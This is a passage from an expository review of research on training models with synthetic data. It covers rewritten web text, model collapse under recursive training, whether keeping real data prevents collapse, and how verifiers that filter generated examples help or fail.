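Mixing synthetic text with web text worked much better than using any synthetic text alone. With a large data budget, models trained on one third rewritten text and two thirds web text reached the same loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, not counting the compute used to rewrite the pages. A mixture with one third synthetic textbooks overtook pure web text after about 20 billion tokens, but a mixture with two thirds never did.

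A better generator did not always produce better training data. Text from an 8-billion-parameter model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model gave no further improvement, and its clear rewritings were consistently worse. Kang and colleagues used only one student size and 5 billion tokens in this test, but their result resembles the decline that Adamkiewicz and colleagues found with newer image generators.

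Rewriting probably worked better than inventing textbooks because it keeps the content of a real page, much as editing keeps most of a real photograph. The comparison also favoured synthetic text because the real web pages were unfiltered, while the test texts included Wikipedia articles and other collections that are cleaner than the average web page. Rewriting may have corrected some of this mismatch between the real training data and the test texts. Simple word counts did not confirm this explanation, however, since the raw web text was closest to the test texts in vocabulary. Synthetic images have no such mismatch to correct on ImageNet, where the real training and test photographs come from the same source.

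### Model collapse

In all these experiments, a model trains once on a generator's output. If each model instead generates the training data for the next, errors can build up. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, call this process model collapse. At first the models lose rare cases. Later their output has little in common with the original data and usually varies much less.

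Random sampling alone can cause the early stage. Suppose one picture in a thousand shows a school bus in snow, and each generator trains on 1,000 pictures made by the previous generator. Even if every generator exactly reproduces the proportions in its training set, there is a 37% chance that the next set has no bus in snow. If that happens, no later generator can produce one. Networks also add errors when they can't represent the data fully or when training doesn't fit them perfectly.

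Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned a small language model, OPT-125m, on Wikipedia text and had it generate a dataset of the same size. They trained the next model on that dataset and repeated the process. Perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words the model is choosing between, rose from 20 to 28. When they kept a random 10% of the original text in each round, performance got only slightly worse.

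In *Self-Consuming Generative Models Go MAD*, Alemohammad, Casco-Rodriguez and colleagues (2024) trained successive image generators, each on the output of the one before. In StyleGAN2 faces, a faint cross-hatched pattern became more visible over a few generations. Handwritten digits from a diffusion model were illegible by the tenth generation. Guidance kept the digits legible but sped up the loss of variety. At a strength equivalent to a guidance scale of only 1.25, the digits stayed realistic, but the model ended up producing about one version of each.

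Keeping a fixed set of real images in the training data slowed the decline, and adding enough fresh real images in every generation stopped it. Most people who train classifiers on synthetic images do only one round, but their generator may itself have been trained on generated images. Alemohammad and colleagues found images from several older generators in LAION-5B, the web collection used to train models such as Stable Diffusion.

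### Whether mixing in real data prevents collapse

Shumailov and colleagues mostly replaced each generation's data with the next generation's. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argue that data on the internet accumulate instead. They trained sequences of small language models on children's stories, and in each round either replaced the existing stories with model-generated ones or added the new stories to the old. Error on the original stories rose when they replaced the data, but stayed level or fell when they added to it.

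They explain the difference with a linear model. If each generation's data replace the last, every round adds the same amount of error, so the hundredth model's error is 100 times the first's. If the old data are kept, round i adds error proportional to 1/i², and the total never exceeds about 1.6 times the first model's error. More data alone does not cap the error. If the synthetic set grows at the same rate but the real data are dropped, the total keeps rising slowly, reaching about 5 times the first model's error after 100 rounds.

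The results for images were less reassuring. With a variational autoencoder trained on celebrity faces, the error still rose when data accumulated, though much more slowly than when new data replaced old, and details such as glasses disappeared from the generated faces.

Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Strong Model Collapse*, reach a much more pessimistic conclusion for a single round of training. In the simplest version of their linear model, the error on real data is approximately

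σ² · d/n + p² · c²

where n is the total number of examples, d the number of inputs, σ² the noise in the labels, p the synthetic share and c² the mismatch between synthetic and real labels. The first term shrinks as the dataset grows. The second does not, so any fixed synthetic share eventually stops progress, even 1%.

In this model, even a small share of synthetic data sets a floor, but the floor may be far too low to notice. With 100 inputs and σ² and c² both equal to 1, a synthetic share of 1% gives a floor of 0.0001, and the first term is larger than that until there are a million examples. With a share of 50%, the floor is 0.25, and the first term falls to that level at 400 examples.

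Dohmatob and colleagues also compare the mixture with a purely real dataset of the same size. Someone who has 10,000 photographs and can't get more needs to know instead whether adding synthetic images beats using the photographs alone. This difference also explains an apparent conflict with Jain and colleagues, who found that a well-chosen weight on the other source always helps when estimating an average. The best weight approaches zero as real data become plentiful, which is the limit Dohmatob and colleagues study.

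In their experiments, the performance of a two-layer network trained on handwritten digits levelled off earlier as the synthetic share of its data rose. A small GPT-2 language model improved more slowly when its training data included synthetic stories. Larger models did worse than smaller ones when trained on a large amount of purely synthetic text. Mikami and colleagues found the opposite for pretraining on renderings and fine-tuning on photographs.

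Kang and colleagues' results contradict the broadest reading of this theory. They estimated the loss that would remain with unlimited data and model size, and it was lower for nearly every mixture with synthetic text than for web text alone. These estimates are extrapolations, however. The test texts also differed from the web text, whereas in the linear model the real training data match the test data perfectly. In addition, the generator had learned from other data, unlike the GPT-2 model that wrote synthetic stories after training on the same stories as its successor. The textbook mixtures, which often raised the loss, look more like what the theory predicts.

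Researchers disagree about model collapse partly because they define it differently. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, count eight definitions in 28 papers. When Alemohammad and colleagues trained face generators on a mixture of real and accumulating synthetic images, the distance from real images doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because quality had fallen. Gerstgrasser and colleagues, looking at the same graph, said that accumulation had avoided collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Gerstgrasser's study, consider the catastrophic scenarios unrealistic but the loss of rare cases a real threat. That loss matters most for an image classifier that has to recognize unusual views, such as a bus from behind.

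### Checking generated examples

*Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures (2026)* describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on synthetic data. This is true if the data is unfiltered, but checking each example before training can change the result because the check adds outside information.

*Beyond Model Collapse* (Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2024) tested training on model output using a task with exact answers, computing the eigenvalues of small matrices. The generator, trained on 200,000 examples, was right to within 1% on 20.2% of matrices. When it generated 50 answers for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time, but the answer it gave the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, so it could produce good answers but not pick them out. A new model trained on 10 million of its unchecked answers did worse than the generator. Training on only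 the correct answers nearly doubled accuracy.

The check doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose a generator mislabels a share p of its examples, and the verifier keeps a correct example with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. Correct examples are then in the majority as long as p is below

p* = 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

In Feng and colleagues' theory of two-class problems with unlimited data, training succeeds completely when the share of generated examples that are wrong is below a threshold, and fails completely when it is above. The threshold is 50% without a verifier. A verifier that keeps 90% of the correct examples and 30% of the wrong ones raises it to 75%.

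Finding a good verifier is harder when there is no exact answer. Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the language model Llama-2 on an eighth of a set of news summaries and had it summarize all the articles. Training on the best eighth of its summaries gave better results than training on the full set written by people. But they chose the best ones by comparing them with the human summaries, which nobody would have in practice. Selecting with Llama-3, a better summarizer, worked about as well as choosing at random, and selecting with Llama-2 itself worked better.

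*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows that, in a linear model, filtering synthetic data with a verifier reduces random error at first, but repeated filtering and retraining pulls the model towards the verifier's own estimate. A stricter verifier changes how fast this happens but not where the model ends up. If the verifier is even slightly biased, the early gains level off and may reverse. In an experiment with handwritten digits, a generator was first trained on 500 real images. After 40 rounds of retraining on its own filtered output, it drew digits that looked about as good as those from a generator trained on all 60,000 real images, whereas the digits degenerated when the output was not filtered.

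A verifier can be too strict even when it has the true answers. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) considers a linear generator that adds random noise to its predictions and a verifier that accepts answers within a set distance of the truth. With little noise, most accepted answers come from cases the generator already predicted well, so it gains little from them. With moderate noise, some accepted answers correct its mistakes. A stricter limit makes the accepted answers more accurate but leaves fewer of them. When retraining updates only some of the model's weights, the error can fall and then rise as the limit tightens.

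Checking answers can also be unnecessary. When Guo and colleagues stopped removing DeepSeek's wrong answers to the physics questions, the share of wrong answers in the training set rose from 3.3% to 43.2%, but the student's best accuracy changed by only 0.3 points. The unfiltered set also included difficult questions that the filter had dropped, which may have made up for the errors. When the questions were kept the same, 15.4% of the answers were wrong and accuracy fell by 0.5 points.

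Filtering generated images can remove butterflies from the class "papillon", a dog breed, but it can't add views that the generator never produces, and it may discard the few unusual views that the generator does produce. Bartkowiak and colleagues found that sets of easily recognized images tended to be worse for training. The filter's own bias also matters. Du and colleagues tried a classifier-based filter, and it helped only when the classifier had trained on images like those in the test.
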